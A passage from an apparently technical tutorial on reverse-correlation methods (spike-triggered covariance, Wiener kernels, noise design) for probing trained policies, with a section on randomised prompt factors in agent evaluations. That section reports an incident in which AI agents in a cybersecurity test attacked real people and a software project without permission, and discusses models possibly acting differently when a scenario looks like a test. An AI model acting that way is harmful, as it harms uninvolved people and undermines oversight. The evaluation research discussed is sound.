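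Rust and colleagues recorded from 59 cells in macaque V1 and found them more complicated than the standard models. The usual model of a simple cell has one filter, but each of their simple cells needed one to three additional filters that raised the firing rate. They also found suppressive filters in 41 of the 59 cells. These counts are lower bounds, because recording more spikes reveals weaker filters.

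To check the unexpected filters, they played them back to some of the cells as movies. The standard two-filter model predicted only a weak response from one complex cell to its sixth filter, but the cell responded strongly, as the fuller model had predicted. The same check takes seconds on a policy: add a recovered direction to an input at several strengths, with both signs, and see whether the action's probability changes as the fitted model predicts. (Even a filter that passes need not correspond to anything the network computes separately.)

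### Volterra and Wiener series

STC makes no use of the size of a graded response such as a logit. A polynomial description does, and it leads to almost the same matrix. A Volterra series writes the output $y$ as

$$y = h_0 + \sum_i h_i x_i + \sum_{i,j} h_{ij}\,x_i x_j + \dots$$

The constant $h_0$ is the zeroth kernel, the weights $h_i$ form the first, and the weights $h_{ij}$ on pairs of inputs form the second. If the inputs include earlier frames, the kernels also describe memory. *A Unifying View of Wiener and Volterra Theory and Polynomial Kernel Regression* (Franz and Schölkopf, 2006) compares the series to a Taylor series with memory.

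The terms are hard to estimate separately because they overlap. For example, $x_1^2$ averages 1 under standard Gaussian noise, so part of the second-order term looks like a constant. Wiener removed the overlap by subtracting from each term whatever the lower orders could explain. For standard Gaussian inputs, his first three terms are

$$G_0 = k_0,\qquad G_1=\sum_i k_i x_i,\qquad G_2=\sum_{i,j}k_{ij}\,x_ix_j-\sum_i k_{ii}$$

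The terms of the series are uncorrelated with one another, so adding a higher-order term does not change the lower ones. Cutting the series off at any order also gives the polynomial of that order with the smallest mean squared error on this noise.

Wiener's own way of measuring the kernels was indirect: he expanded each one in a fixed set of functions and measured the coefficients. Lee and Schetzen found a simpler one, which they described first in *Statistical Communication Theory*, part of an MIT progress report, and then in *Measurement of the Wiener Kernels of a Non-linear System by Cross-correlation* (1965). Their method multiplies the output by delayed copies of the input and averages the product. All it needs is a record of the noise and of the output, for which they suggested a two-track magnetic tape. In the notation used here,

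$$k_0=\langle y\rangle,\qquad k_i=\langle y\,x_i\rangle,\qquad k_{ij}=\tfrac12\langle (y-k_0)\,x_ix_j\rangle$$

where the angle brackets stand for an average over the noise. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the first kernel has to be divided by $\sigma^2$ and the second by $\sigma^4$. From the third order on, the experimenter should also subtract the predictions of the lower orders from $y$ before averaging.

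For the braking policy, $y$ is 1 when the policy brakes and 0 otherwise. Its $k_0$ is 0.317, its first kernel is zero, and its second kernel's only non-zero entry is $k_{11}=0.242$.

### What the second kernel measures

The first kernel is the triggered average multiplied by the frequency of the action. The second is closely related to STC. If the policy takes the action on a fraction $p$ of the inputs, $a$ is the triggered average and $I$ is the covariance matrix of the noise, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, then the matrix $K$ of second-order weights is

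$$K = \frac{p}{2}\left(\hat C - I + a a^{\mathsf T}\right)$$

When the average is zero, $K$ and $\hat C$ therefore have the same eigenvectors. A logit has no triggering inputs, so its analysis uses the eigenvectors of $K$ instead of those of $\hat C$. Moving the input away from zero in either direction along an eigenvector raises the logit on average if the eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if the eigenvalue is negative.

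$K$ is also half the average matrix of second derivatives of the output. This follows from two applications of the Gaussian identity that connected the triggered average to the average slope. So the first kernel measures the output's average slope, and the second measures its average curvature.

Second derivatives calculated directly from the weights, without noise, miss the curvature in the logits of many networks. A rectified linear unit outputs zero for negative input and passes positive input unchanged, so a network with no other nonlinearity computes a function made of linear pieces. Its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and all its curvature is in the creases between the pieces. Averaging over noise captures that curvature. For example, an output equal to $|x_1|$ has a second derivative of zero everywhere except at the crease, but its second kernel has an entry of 0.40.

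A second-order Wiener model uses the matrix as its last term, so it assumes that the output is quadratic in the stimulus. STC uses the matrix only to find directions, then measures the nonlinear function along them. Schwartz and colleagues point out that a quadratic model suits the complex cell but cannot express divisive gain control.

### Why many orders are needed

A low-order polynomial fits thresholds and saturation poorly because it bends gradually and keeps growing. Approximating a threshold's sharp corner or the flat stretch of saturation takes many terms that cancel one another. The second-order model of the braking policy is $0.317+0.242(x_1^2-1)$. It predicts a braking probability of 7.5% at $x_1=0$, where the policy never brakes, and 2.25 at $x_1=3$. It accounts for 54% of the variance in the policy's responses, and including every order up to the tenth raises this only to 79%.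 A histogram of the responses along the single direction that STC finds would describe the policy almost perfectly.

High orders are also expensive. Because $k_{ij}$ equals $k_{ji}$, a kernel of order $n$ on $m$ inputs has $(n+m-1)!/(n!\,(m-1)!)$ distinct entries.

| Inputs | Second order | Third order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 state variables | 210 | 1,540 |
| 576 blocks | 166,176 | 32 million |
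| 28,224 pixels | 398 million | 3.7 trillion |

The covariance matrix in STC has as many entries as the second kernel. STC needs less data than this size suggests because it uses only the few eigenvectors that stand out. However, storing and decomposing the full matrix for 28,224 pixels is still a large job, and the nested test repeats it at least 1,000 times. Using 576 blocks instead of individual pixels makes the computation easy.

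Regression reduces the amount of data needed, as it does for the triggered average. Franz and Schölkopf say that cross-correlation typically takes tens of thousands of input-output pairs to converge, and they cite earlier work in which regression produced models that were orders of magnitude more accurate. Ordinary regression has to solve for every coefficient at once, which is impossible with 398 million of them. Franz and Schölkopf avoid listing the coefficients. They compare two inputs on all their products of order $n$ by multiplying the inputs component by component, adding up the results and raising the sum to the power $n$. The regression then solves for one weight per training input, however high the order. This reduces the computation, but 50,000 inputs still cannot determine 398 million coefficients, so many different kernels would fit the data equally well.

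### Recent work on Volterra kernels and networks

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure the Wiener or Volterra kernels of a trained policy. Researchers have instead mostly built networks out of Volterra terms and trained the kernels as weights. *VNODE* (2025) notes that the computation required has limited Volterra filters in practice to second order, and that later designs reach higher orders by stacking second-order filters. *KVNN* (2026) and *Learning with Volterra Neural Networks* (2026) replace the full table of coefficients with a small set of learned components for each order, using a shortcut much like Franz and Schölkopf's.

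Such networks can be very compact. Tarafdar (2026), in *Interpretable and Frugal Learning Systems Employing Multiresolution Pyramids and Volterra Kernels*, estimated atmospheric humidity at different heights from microwave measurements with a model of only 384 parameters. Researchers can inspect the kernels of models built this way directly, but that doesn't help with a policy already trained in another form.

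Two papers come closer. *HiPPO Zoo* (2026) trained a sequence model with a quadratic output stage to imitate a benchmark system whose second-order kernel was known. The kernel recovered from the trained model matched the true one, and training converged faster than with an ordinary neural network as the output stage. *Reconstructing the information processing capacity of physical systems from noisy observations* (2026) studied a small recurrent system in which each step subtracts the square of the previous state, and used algebra to separate the state into parts that are first order in the input, second order and so on. This works because squaring is the system's only nonlinearity. The layers of a typical policy contain thresholds, so the experimenter would have to estimate the kernels from the policy's responses to noise.

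### Maximally informative dimensions

STC detects only changes in variance and requires Gaussian inputs. Sharpee, Rust and Bialek removed both restrictions in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals* (2004) by comparing whole distributions. For any direction $v$, their method sorts the values of $v\cdot x$ into bins and calculates

$$I(v)=\sum_b P_v(b\mid\text{action})\,\log_2\frac{P_v(b\mid\text{action})}{P_v(b)}$$

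where $P_v(b)$ is the share of all inputs in bin $b$ and $P_v(b\mid\text{action})$ is the share of triggering inputs there. The result is the information, in bits, that an occurrence of the action carries about the input's position along $v$. It is zero if the two distributions match. A search algorithm then adjusts $v$ to make $I(v)$ as large as possible, and can do the same for several directions together.

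The most information any direction can give is the total information per action, which is $\log_2(1/p)$ for a policy that always responds the same way to the same input. This is 1.66 bits for the braking policy and 1 bit for the same-sign policy. The direction $x_1$ gives all 1.66 bits for the braking policy, so no other direction is needed. For the same-sign policy, $x_1$ and $x_2$ each give 0 bits alone, their sum and difference give 0.28 bits each, and only $x_1$ and $x_2$ together give the full bit. The method can also detect the policy that acts when $x_1x_2x_3$ is positive, because the triggering inputs are skewed along $x_1+x_2+x_3$ even though their mean and variance match those of all inputs.

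Sharpee and colleagues tested the method on patches of natural photographs, which are strongly correlated and far from Gaussian. Their model simple cell fired when one filter's output, plus some noise, crossed a threshold. Even with the equivalent of unlimited data, the spike-triggered average corrected for correlations overlapped with the true filter by only about 0.14, where 1 is a perfect match. The most informative direction, estimated from about 50,000 spikes, overlapped by 0.92.

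The model complex cell fired when either of two filters had a large positive or negative output. One direction captured about 60% of the information per spike, but even a random direction often does as well in photographs, because their pixels are correlated. Two directions captured about 90%, which matched the true filters to within the error of the estimate.

The disadvantage is that the search is difficult. Pillow and Simoncelli warn in *Dimensionality reduction in neural models* (2006) that estimating information takes a lot of data and that the search easily gets stuck at a local maximum, a direction that is better than its neighbours but not the best. They note that published examples had recovered only one or two directions. White noise makes the search harder, because a random starting direction carries almost no information and gives little indication of which way to move. The triggered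 average or an STC eigenvector would be a better starting point.

Pillow and Simoncelli propose a compromise that calculates the information from the mean and covariance alone, as if the triggering inputs were Gaussian. It takes little computing and ranks the directions found by averaging and by STC on one scale. It also combines changes in mean and variance along the same direction, which the usual STC procedure can miss because it removes the average first. For a standard model of a spiking neuron, their best single filter kept 10% more information than either the average or the lowest-variance eigenvector.

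However, the Gaussian assumption can distort the ranking. For the same-sign policy, the resulting formula gives 0.27 bits for the difference and only 0.10 bits for the sum, although the true value is 0.28 bits for both.

### Choosing a method

The first step is to compute the triggered average and measure how well it predicts the policy's responses to new noise. If it predicts them well, no further analysis is needed.

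If it doesn't, and the inputs are Gaussian, STC is suitable for actions and the eigenvectors of the second Wiener kernel are suitable for logits. If there are thousands of pixels, they need to be grouped into blocks first. When several directions pass the nested test, Pillow and Simoncelli's measure can help decide which to keep. The entries of the second kernel are worth reading individually only when the inputs are few and have names, as with 20 state variables. In that case the third kernel is also feasible to compute.

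Maximally informative dimensions is suitable when the inputs cannot be Gaussian, or when STC finds nothing and the predictions are still poor. The search should be limited to one or two directions, and the information they carry should be checked on held-out inputs, because finite samples inflate the estimate. If the information from two directions is still far below $\log_2(1/p)$, the policy probably depends on more features of its input than any of these methods can recover from noise. Varying a few meaningful quantities, such as a pedestrian's position and brightness, is then more promising than collecting more data on pixels.

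## Choosing the noise and the inputs to vary

The axes of an experiment are the quantities that the experimenter sets at random, and they need not be pixels. Schwartz and colleagues mention experiments on neurons that varied the strengths of a set of sine waves or the velocity of a moving pattern. Whichever axes the experimenter chooses, the neuron has to respond reasonably often to random combinations of their values, and a linear-nonlinear model that takes them as inputs has to describe the response well.

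### What to vary

Pixels can fail both conditions when the subject is a policy. Suppose a car brakes for any pedestrian within a metre of the middle of its lane. Pixel noise almost never contains a pedestrian, and no single set of pixel weights covers every position in that strip. The experimenter could instead render a pedestrian and draw its sideways position from a Gaussian distribution centred on the middle of the lane, with a standard deviation of one metre. The car then brakes on 68% of the trials. On those trials the average position is still zero, because left and right cancel, but the variance is 0.29, compared with 1 across all trials. With only one axis, a plot of braking frequency against position shows the whole rule, so the experimenter doesn't need to calculate the variance.

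However, the results cover only the chosen axes. Schwartz and colleagues point out that an experiment with grey stimuli cannot predict responses to colour, and one with coarse stimuli cannot predict responses to finer detail. Likewise, an experimenter who moves pedestrians around but never changes the dashboard will not discover that a policy depends on the brake light. An axis can also change several things at once. If a pedestrian's shadow moves with the pedestrian, the results don't show which of the two the policy uses.

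Wavelets and generative codes lie between pixels and objects. A Gabor wavelet is a small patch of stripes that fades out at its edges, and adding several hundred of them with random strengths gives an image with smooth edges and textures. A generative model turns a short list of random numbers, called a code, into a realistic image. Both reduce the number of dimensions. At 100 events per dimension, varying 784 pixels takes 78,400 events, while varying a code of 250 numbers takes 25,000.

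When each image is a random mixture of fixed patterns, the experimenter should average the random numbers, not the images. Suppose each image is $x = Bz$, where the columns of $B$ are the patterns and $z$ is a list of independent Gaussian numbers. If the policy weights the pixels by $w$, the average of $z$ is proportional to $B^{\mathsf T}w$, which measures how strongly the policy responds to each pattern. The average image is proportional to $BB^{\mathsf T}w$, so it is a mixture of the patterns whatever the policy does. If all the patterns look like pedestrians, the average image will too, even for a policy that uses a single pixel.

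### The base observation

The base observation is the real or blank observation that the experimenter adds noise to. A blank base is far from the situations the policy learned in, and the policy may take the same action throughout. The policy usually behaves more sensibly with a real frame, but the resulting map applies only to observations like that frame.

The choice of base input can reverse the map. Suppose the brake logit equals $x^2$, where $x$ is a pedestrian's brightness relative to the road. If the base has brightness $b$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the average product of noise and response is $2b\sigma^2$. This is positive for a bright pedestrian, so the map shows that extra brightness favours braking. For a dark pedestrian the map shows the opposite, and for one who matches the road it is blank. Each map is correct for its own base. Pooling the noise from bright and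 dark pedestrians would cancel their opposite effects, so it is safer to compute a map for each base and compare the maps before averaging.

### How large the noise should be

Larger noise moves the action more, so it needs fewer trials, but it tests the policy further from the base. In the steering example, reducing the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the number of left turns needed for the same accuracy by about 50, while raising it from 1 to 3 cuts the number by 44%. Using the exact logit avoids most of the extra trials that small noise requires, because there is no random choice of action to average out.

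Goldin, Lefebvre and colleagues (2022), in *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina*, describe a practical way to choose the noise strength. They added faint checkerboards to photographs and showed them to retinas from mice and axolotls. First they presented a few fixed checkerboards at seven strengths, 25 times each, and looked for the weakest strength that visibly changed the number of spikes. This was 12.5% of full strength for mice and 3.125% for axolotls. Any noise slightly changes a deterministic policy's logits, so the criterion for a policy has to be a change large enough to matter, such as a shift of a few percentage points in the probability of braking.

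Pixel values also have a limited range. If the range is 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 pushes a pixel whose value is 0.9 past the maximum on 16% of trials. Clipping those values to 1 gives the noise at that pixel a negative mean and removes a quarter of its variance, so it is no longer Gaussian. One solution is to average the noise from before clipping and treat clipping as the first step of the policy. The noise is then exactly Gaussian, but the map understates this pixel's weight by 16% if the logit is linear. Using smaller noise also reduces clipping.

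### Biases that more data does not remove

The shape of the noise distribution matters as well as its size. Suppose a policy weights two inputs by $w=(0.8, 0.6)$ and acts when the weighted sum exceeds a threshold. With independent Gaussian noise of equal variance, the two components of the average triggering input have the same ratio as the weights, 1 to 0.75, at any threshold.

| Noise | Threshold | Average, scaled so that the first entry is 1 |
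| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian | Any | (1, 0.75) |
| Sparse | 0.7 | (1, 0) |
| Uniform | 1.3 | (1, 0.99) |

Sparse noise sets one input to 1 or −1 and leaves the others at zero. The only resulting pair with a weighted sum above 0.7 is (1, 0), so the average lies on the first axis and the second input seems irrelevant. Uniform noise draws each input evenly between −1 and 1, which fills a square. The weighted sum reaches its maximum of 1.4 at the corner (1, 1), and the pairs with sums above 1.3 all lie in a small triangle there. Their average points almost at the corner, as if the two weights were equal. More data makes both estimates more precise but does not correct them. Schwartz and colleagues found the same two biases in simulations with a smoother nonlinear function.

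They add that uniform noise causes no bias if the response is linear, or if it is zero for negative sums and linear for positive ones. Each input $x$ is as common as its opposite, $-x$, and in the second case the pair contributes half as much to the average of input times response as it would with a fully linear response, so the average's direction is unchanged. This is another argument for using a logit, instead of the action itself, that is close to linear over the range of the noise.

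Binary noise, in which each input takes one of two values, can make STC identify filters that the policy does not have. Suppose three inputs are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the policy acts when $0.8x_1+0.6x_2$ exceeds 1, which happens only when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1. The direction $(0.6, -0.8, 0)$ is at right angles to the weights and has no influence on the action. But every triggering input has the same value along it, −0.2, so the variance there falls from 1 to 0, and STC would wrongly identify the direction as a strong suppressive filter.

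Schwartz and colleagues found that binary stimuli gave four low eigenvalues in a simulated neuron with divisive gain control, although the neuron had only two suppressive filters. They then grouped the stimuli by their projection onto the triggered average and rescaled each group to equalise its variance in the other directions. This removed the two false filters, but the researchers warn that the correction is only partial and that no general remedy exists.

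Neuroscientists still use binary and sparse noise because their higher contrast makes neurons fire more. With a policy, there is usually little reason to avoid Gaussian noise, except for inputs that have only two values, such as a warning light. For those inputs, a useful check from Schwartz and colleagues is to simulate a model with a single filter on the same inputs and run STC on its responses. Any additional filter that passes the significance test must be false.

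### Correlated inputs and whitening

Inputs taken from recordings are usually correlated. Suppose two Gaussian inputs have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the policy uses only the first. When the first input is high, the second is on average 0.8 times as high, so the triggered average weights them 1 to 0.8.

Whitening corrects this by multiplying the average by the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix $C$:

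$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad C^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.8\end{pmatrix}=\frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1-0.64\\-0.8+0.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

The result is 1 to 0, which is correct. The same calculation on the 100 recorded driving frames would identify the dashboard light as the only input that the light-driven policy uses, but only because the light and the pedestrian differ in two of the frames. Without those two frames, the two inputs would be identical and $C$ would have no inverse.

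Whitening also magnifies errors in the directions where the inputs vary least. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, the variance is 1.8 along the sum of the two inputs and 0.2 along their difference, so after whitening the typical error is three times as large along the difference. *Estimating Receptive Fields from Responses to Natural Stimuli with Asymmetric Intensity Distributions* (Lesica, Ishii and colleagues, 2008) notes that in natural stimuli the largest and smallest variances can differ by several orders of magnitude. A ratio of 10,000 would make the error 100 times as large in the least variable direction. The usual remedy is to leave out the directions with the smallest variances, but the map then contains no detail in those directions, even if the policy depends on it.

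A more basic problem is that whitening removes only the correlations between inputs. Gaussian inputs have no other kind of dependence, but natural images do. For example, let $x_1$ be a standard Gaussian input, and let

$$x_2=\frac{x_1^2-1}{\sqrt2}$$

so that $x_2$ is large whenever $x_1$ is far from zero in either direction. Both inputs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is zero. Whitening therefore changes nothing. Now suppose the policy brakes when $x_1$ exceeds 1 and ignores $x_2$. On the braking trials, $x_1$ averages 1.53 and $x_2$ averages 1.08, so the whitened map gives a substantial weight to an input that has no effect.

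If the response had been a linear function of $x_1$, the map would have been correct, because the two inputs are uncorrelated. The error comes from combining a nonlinear response with non-Gaussian inputs. Both conditions hold when a deep network is shown driving footage, since the network is nonlinear and the footage is non-Gaussian. Lesica and colleagues obtained a similar error even with independent inputs, which they drew from a lopsided exponential distribution and passed through a simple threshold.

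They give more weight to inputs that are rare compared with others of the same length, which makes the distribution effectively symmetric. This requires an estimate of how probable each input is, and they caution that the correction may work less well as the number of dimensions grows. Sharpee, Rust and Bialek's search for maximally informative dimensions avoids the problem. For a policy, the simplest solution is to generate independent Gaussian noise, provided the policy still behaves sensibly on such inputs.

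### Borji and Lin's noise experiments

Image classifiers often did not behave sensibly when Borji and Lin fed them noise in 2019. Their convolutional digit classifier, for instance, classified most of the white noise as an 8, and the noise averaged by predicted digit made poor templates for real digits.

Borji and Lin then made structured noise that was closer to real images. They described each of the 60,000 training digits as a weighted sum of 960 Gabor wavelets, and reduced the weights to the 250 combinations that explained 96.1% of their variance. Each noise image was a random mixture of those combinations. They did the same for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with more wavelets and 600 combinations per colour channel. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting templates. Guessing would give 10%.

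| Test images | White noise | Structured noise | Average training images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 25.8% | 35.5% | 63.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 23.7% | 21.7% | 28.7% |

Structured noise helped on digits but not on CIFAR-10. The improvement on digits is hard to interpret because the noise was made from patterns in real digits, and an average of such images can contain only those patterns. Borji and Lin computed the templates in the last column from the labelled training images, without using any network, and these beat the noise templates on both data sets. Templates can therefore score well on real images by resembling the data, whether or not the network uses the same features.

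The same objection applies to Borji and Lin's third kind of noise, which came from autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and rebuild it. They trained these only briefly, so that the rebuilt images had faint traces of digits. About 100 images were then enough to produce digit-like averages. This greatly reduced the number of images needed, but much of the resemblance to digits was already in the noise.

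The results on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, were much weaker. The templates from ResNet152, the network that left 564 classes empty, classified images correctly 0.18% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Borji and Lin made this noise from the CIFAR-10 patterns at 32 by 32 pixels, but the network had learned from images of 224 by 224 pixels. This mismatch may account for some of the empty classes.

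Using real images as a base was more promising. Borji and Lin mixed a 1 or a 7 with noise and used a two-way classifier to tell them apart. With about ten million trials, the templates were clearest when the digit was visible, and they kept roughly the same shape in noise alone. White noise can also be informative without a realistic base, since Borji and Lin could average it to find small patches they had planted in the training images.

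### Artificial or natural inputs

Neuroscientists have argued over the same choice, and in December 2005 *Nature Neuroscience* published two opposing essays on it. In *A natural approach to studying vision*, Felsen and Dan (2005) wrote that the aim is to understand how the brain processes stimuli from its natural environment, which requires measuring its responses to them. Most ideas about sensory processing had come from experiments with simple artificial stimuli, and a growing number of researchers doubted that these were enough to explain sensory processing in real-life tasks.

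Rust and Movshon (2005) disagreed with this line of thinking in *In praise of artifice*, arguing that researchers should use natural images to test models, not to build them. Their main objection is the confounding described above. When a feature of a natural image coincides with a spike, the neuron may be responding to that feature or to another that tends to accompany it. Researchers can separate the two only by making assumptions about how the neuron works. They also point out that the major additions to the standard model of V1, such as gain control and suppression from outside the receptive field, all came from experiments with artificial stimuli. A model's failure on photographs doesn't reveal what the model is missing, so researchers have to design artificial stimuli to find out.

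Schwartz and colleagues describe a comparison of noise and natural images in V1. The first two filters found for complex cells were similar with both kinds of stimulus. Finding them took far fewer natural images than noise stimuli, probably because the natural images made the neurons fire more, but the natural images also produced false filters.

Rust and Movshon make an exception for exploring neurons whose circuitry is unknown, such as those in higher areas of the cortex, where natural stimuli may be the best or even the only way to start. A newly trained policy is probably closer to that case than to V1, since nobody has a standard model of it. But experimenters have much more control over a policy's input than over a brain's, so they rarely need to accept the correlations in natural footage.

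### Small noise around real images

Goldin and colleagues combined the two approaches. They flashed each photograph many times, each time with a different faint checkerboard on top, and averaged the checkerboards, weighting each by the number of spikes it evoked. The photograph kept the cell in a natural state, while the checkerboards were random and unrelated to the scene. They call the result a local spike-triggered average, and they obtained one for at least one photograph in 443 of 634 mouse cells and 48 of 50 axolotl cells.

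For about 14% of the mouse cells and 17% of the axolotl cells, the sign of the average depended on the photograph. Extra light in the same part of the scene made the cell fire more on one photograph and less on another. A linear-nonlinear model whose nonlinear function only rises cannot reproduce this. Goldin and colleagues also fitted a small convolutional network to the responses to unaltered photographs, and it predicted many of the reversals. Across 2,910 photographs, the network predicted reversals in 54% of the modelled mouse cells and 66% of the modelled axolotl cells. The experiment used at most eight photographs per retina, so the measured shares may be too low.

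Most of these cells seemed to respond to local contrast, much like the brake logit $x^2$. Contrast increases when a bright area gets brighter or a dark one gets darker. In a further experiment, the researchers showed photographs and their negatives, and 57% of the reversing cells reliably switched sign between the two. A single average over all photographs would be misleading for such a cell, but changes in its local averages from one photograph to the next reveal a simple rule.

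For a policy that receives images, the best starting point is probably to pick frames from ordinary driving, add small Gaussian noise to each and compute a separate map for every frame. With exact logits and 576 blocks instead of pixels, regression on ten noise images per block would take 5,760 inputs per frame. A hundred frames would take 576,000, about half the number needed for the single action-triggered map of the same blocks. The frames should include situations in which the policy behaves differently, because each map applies only to frames similar to the one it was computed from.

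### Randomising the wording of prompts

A language-model agent carries out tasks by writing commands and reading the results, so its input is text. Random words resemble an ordinary prompt as little as a white-noise image resembles a street scene. Experimenters therefore vary prompt factors, which are features of the prompt with a few alternatives each, such as the tone of a request or the stakes of a task.

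The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) changed one such factor, what a model was told about its target, when it investigated an incident from July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in a cybersecurity test that month took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. They had access to the open internet, and AISI had switched off some safety filters. In October 2026, AISI published an analysis of why one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had attacked a real software project. The attack rate did not fall when AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. When asked separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful.

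The statement did not reduce attacks in that scenario, but it might matter in another one. Perhaps other details made the scenario look like a test, and the statement would have had an effect without them. The following attack rates are invented to illustrate this.

| | No information about the target | Told that the target is a real person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scenario looks like a test | 60% | 60% |
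| Scenario looks real | 60% | 20% |

An experimenter who tries the statement only in the first row finds no effect, but averaged over both rows, the statement lowers the attack rate by 20 percentage points.

Changing one factor at a time resembles sparse noise, because every prompt differs from the baseline along a single axis. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) uses this design, with changes such as swapping the order of the action labels and adding a moralising description of the game. The design works well for checking whether a result survives small changes in presentation, but it cannot show how two changes interact.

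Setting every factor independently at random reveals interactions between factors and gives more precise estimates from the same number of runs than changing one factor at a time. With five factors of two settings each and 1,000 runs, the randomised design estimates each factor's effect by comparing about 500 runs with the other 500. Changing one factor at a time splits the same runs into a baseline and five variants of about 167 each. For an attack rate near 50%, the standard error of an effect is 3.2 percentage points in the randomised design and 5.5 when changing one factor at a time. In the randomised design, an interaction between two factors has twice the standard error of a single effect, 6.3 points, so estimating it as precisely takes about four times as many runs.

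Survey researchers have a name for the quantity that such a design estimates. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options whose attributes vary at random. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines the average marginal component effect of changing attribute $j$ from $\ell_0$ to $\ell$, which in short form is

$$E\left[\bar Y(\ell, A_{-j})-\bar Y(\ell_0, A_{-j})\right]$$

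Here $\bar Y$ is the probability that people choose an option, and $A_{-j}$ stands for all the option's attributes except $j$. For an agent, $\bar Y$ is the probability of the action. If the experimenter codes the two levels of a factor as 1 and −1, the average product of code and response is half this effect. This average corresponds to an entry in the first Wiener kernel. Interactions between pairs of factors correspond to the second kernel's off-diagonal entries.

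The average effect depends on how often each combination occurs. If 90% of the prompts in the invented example looked like tests, the statement's average effect would be 4 points instead of 20. Equal frequencies are convenient for finding interactions, but an estimate of the effect in actual use has to weight each combination by how often it occurs there.

Several studies vary many factors together. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) varies a system-level setting and four manipulative styles in the user's message, such as personal derogation and denial of reality, and tests all 32 combinations on the same questions. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) gives agents a version of the marshmallow test, in which they can take a reward early or hold out. It varies whether agents see what others do, their stated age, how much they crave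 the reward and whether they must use a tool for questioning themselves. It runs each of eight models about 165 times on each of the 64 combinations, for a total of 84,540 runs.

Testing every possible interaction would produce many false positives. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) limits them by specifying twelve hypotheses in advance. Seven concern single hotel attributes, and five concern interactions, such as whether the number of reviews changes the effect of the rating. The analysis also accounts for each hotel's position in the list, because position effects could otherwise be mistaken for a preference.

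The same kind of data can suggest what drove an individual choice. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) fits a logistic regression to a model's choices between two options with four attributes each. For each choice, it treats the attribute that contributes most to the predicted answer as the driver. The regression is a linear-nonlinear model with four inputs, and it can be wrong in the same ways as other such models, for instance if the effect of one attribute depends on another.

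Choosing the factors to vary takes as much care as choosing axes for an image. *Green Shielding* (2026) favours factors that an experimenter can change without assuming anything about another factor. For example, it avoids varying how confidently a user holds a mistaken belief, because the prompt would have to contain such a belief. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) varies the stakes of a task by changing the background description while keeping the agent's central conflict the same.

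Even then, the wording can change more than the intended factor. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tests agents on classic psychology experiments, including one on conformity, and describes some agents as "warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly". That description is close to an instruction to conform, so a rise in conformity may show only that the agent followed the prompt. The paper acknowledges this overlap and reports plans for a version that describes behaviour instead.

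*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) measured how much wording can affect scores. Two models each rewrote 1,000 complaints in the voices of 36 personas, and each version was scored with six orders of the answer options, giving 432,000 scores. Persona effects shared by both rewriting models accounted for 1.6% of the variation in scores within a complaint, while differences between the two models accounted for 47%. With only one rewriting model, a researcher could not have separated a persona's effect from that model's way of expressing it. Each level of a factor therefore needs several independent wordings, preferably from different writers or models, and the choice among them should also be randomised.

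## Policies with memory and feedback

A policy with memory can act on something it observed many steps ago, and an agent's actions change what it observes next. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a notation that covers both:

$$z_t\sim\rho(z_{t-1},x_t),\quad a_t\sim\pi(z_t),\quad s_{t+1}\sim\tau(s_t,a_t),\quad x_{t+1}\sim\omega(s_{t+1})$$

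The agent combines its previous internal state $z_{t-1}$ with the new observation $x_t$, then chooses the action $a_t$ from the result. The action changes the world state $s$, which produces the next observation. The past can therefore influence an action through both the agent's memory and the world.

### Estimating a filter over time

To extend the action-triggered average to policies with memory, the experimenter computes it from the inputs $k$ steps before each action, which gives one map for each lag $k$.

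Suppose a policy receives one Gaussian number $x_t$ per step, keeps a running total $h_t = 0.8h_{t-1}+x_t$, and brakes whenever the total is above zero. Its true weights on the current and earlier inputs are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on. Averaging those inputs over all braking steps gives values in the same proportions, as the table shows. The weight falls to 11% of its first value after 10 steps and 1% after 20, so a window of about 20 steps captures nearly all of the input's influence.

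| Steps included | Lag 0 | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All braking steps | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Only steps on which braking starts | 1.17 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.15 |

The second row is very different because braking can start only if the total was below zero one step earlier, so the earlier inputs tend to be negative. The policy adds up its inputs with positive weights, but an experimenter who averages only the starts might conclude that it responds to a sudden increase. Both rows are correct, but only the first is proportional to the weights. If the logit is available, the experimenter can avoid this problem by using its value at every step.

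The experimenter can also align the inputs to the start of the episode. This works well for tasks with one decision per episode, and it can reveal whether the policy treats early and late observations differently. Aligning the inputs to the action works well when actions recur at unpredictable times, and it shows how long before the action the relevant inputs occur.

Fitting a separate map for every lag takes many weights, but fitting one spatial map and one weight per lag takes far fewer. *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex* (2026) used this kind of regression to predict monkeys' choices from 12 orientations in 16 video frames. It fitted 12 orientation weights and 16 frame weights instead of 192 weights for all the combinations. It also fitted three terms for bias and random errors. For a policy, 576 image blocks over 20 steps would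 need 596 weights instead of 11,520. This works only if the policy uses the same spatial pattern at every lag, so it would fail for a policy that responds to pedestrians in recent frames and to road signs in older ones.

### The drift diffusion model

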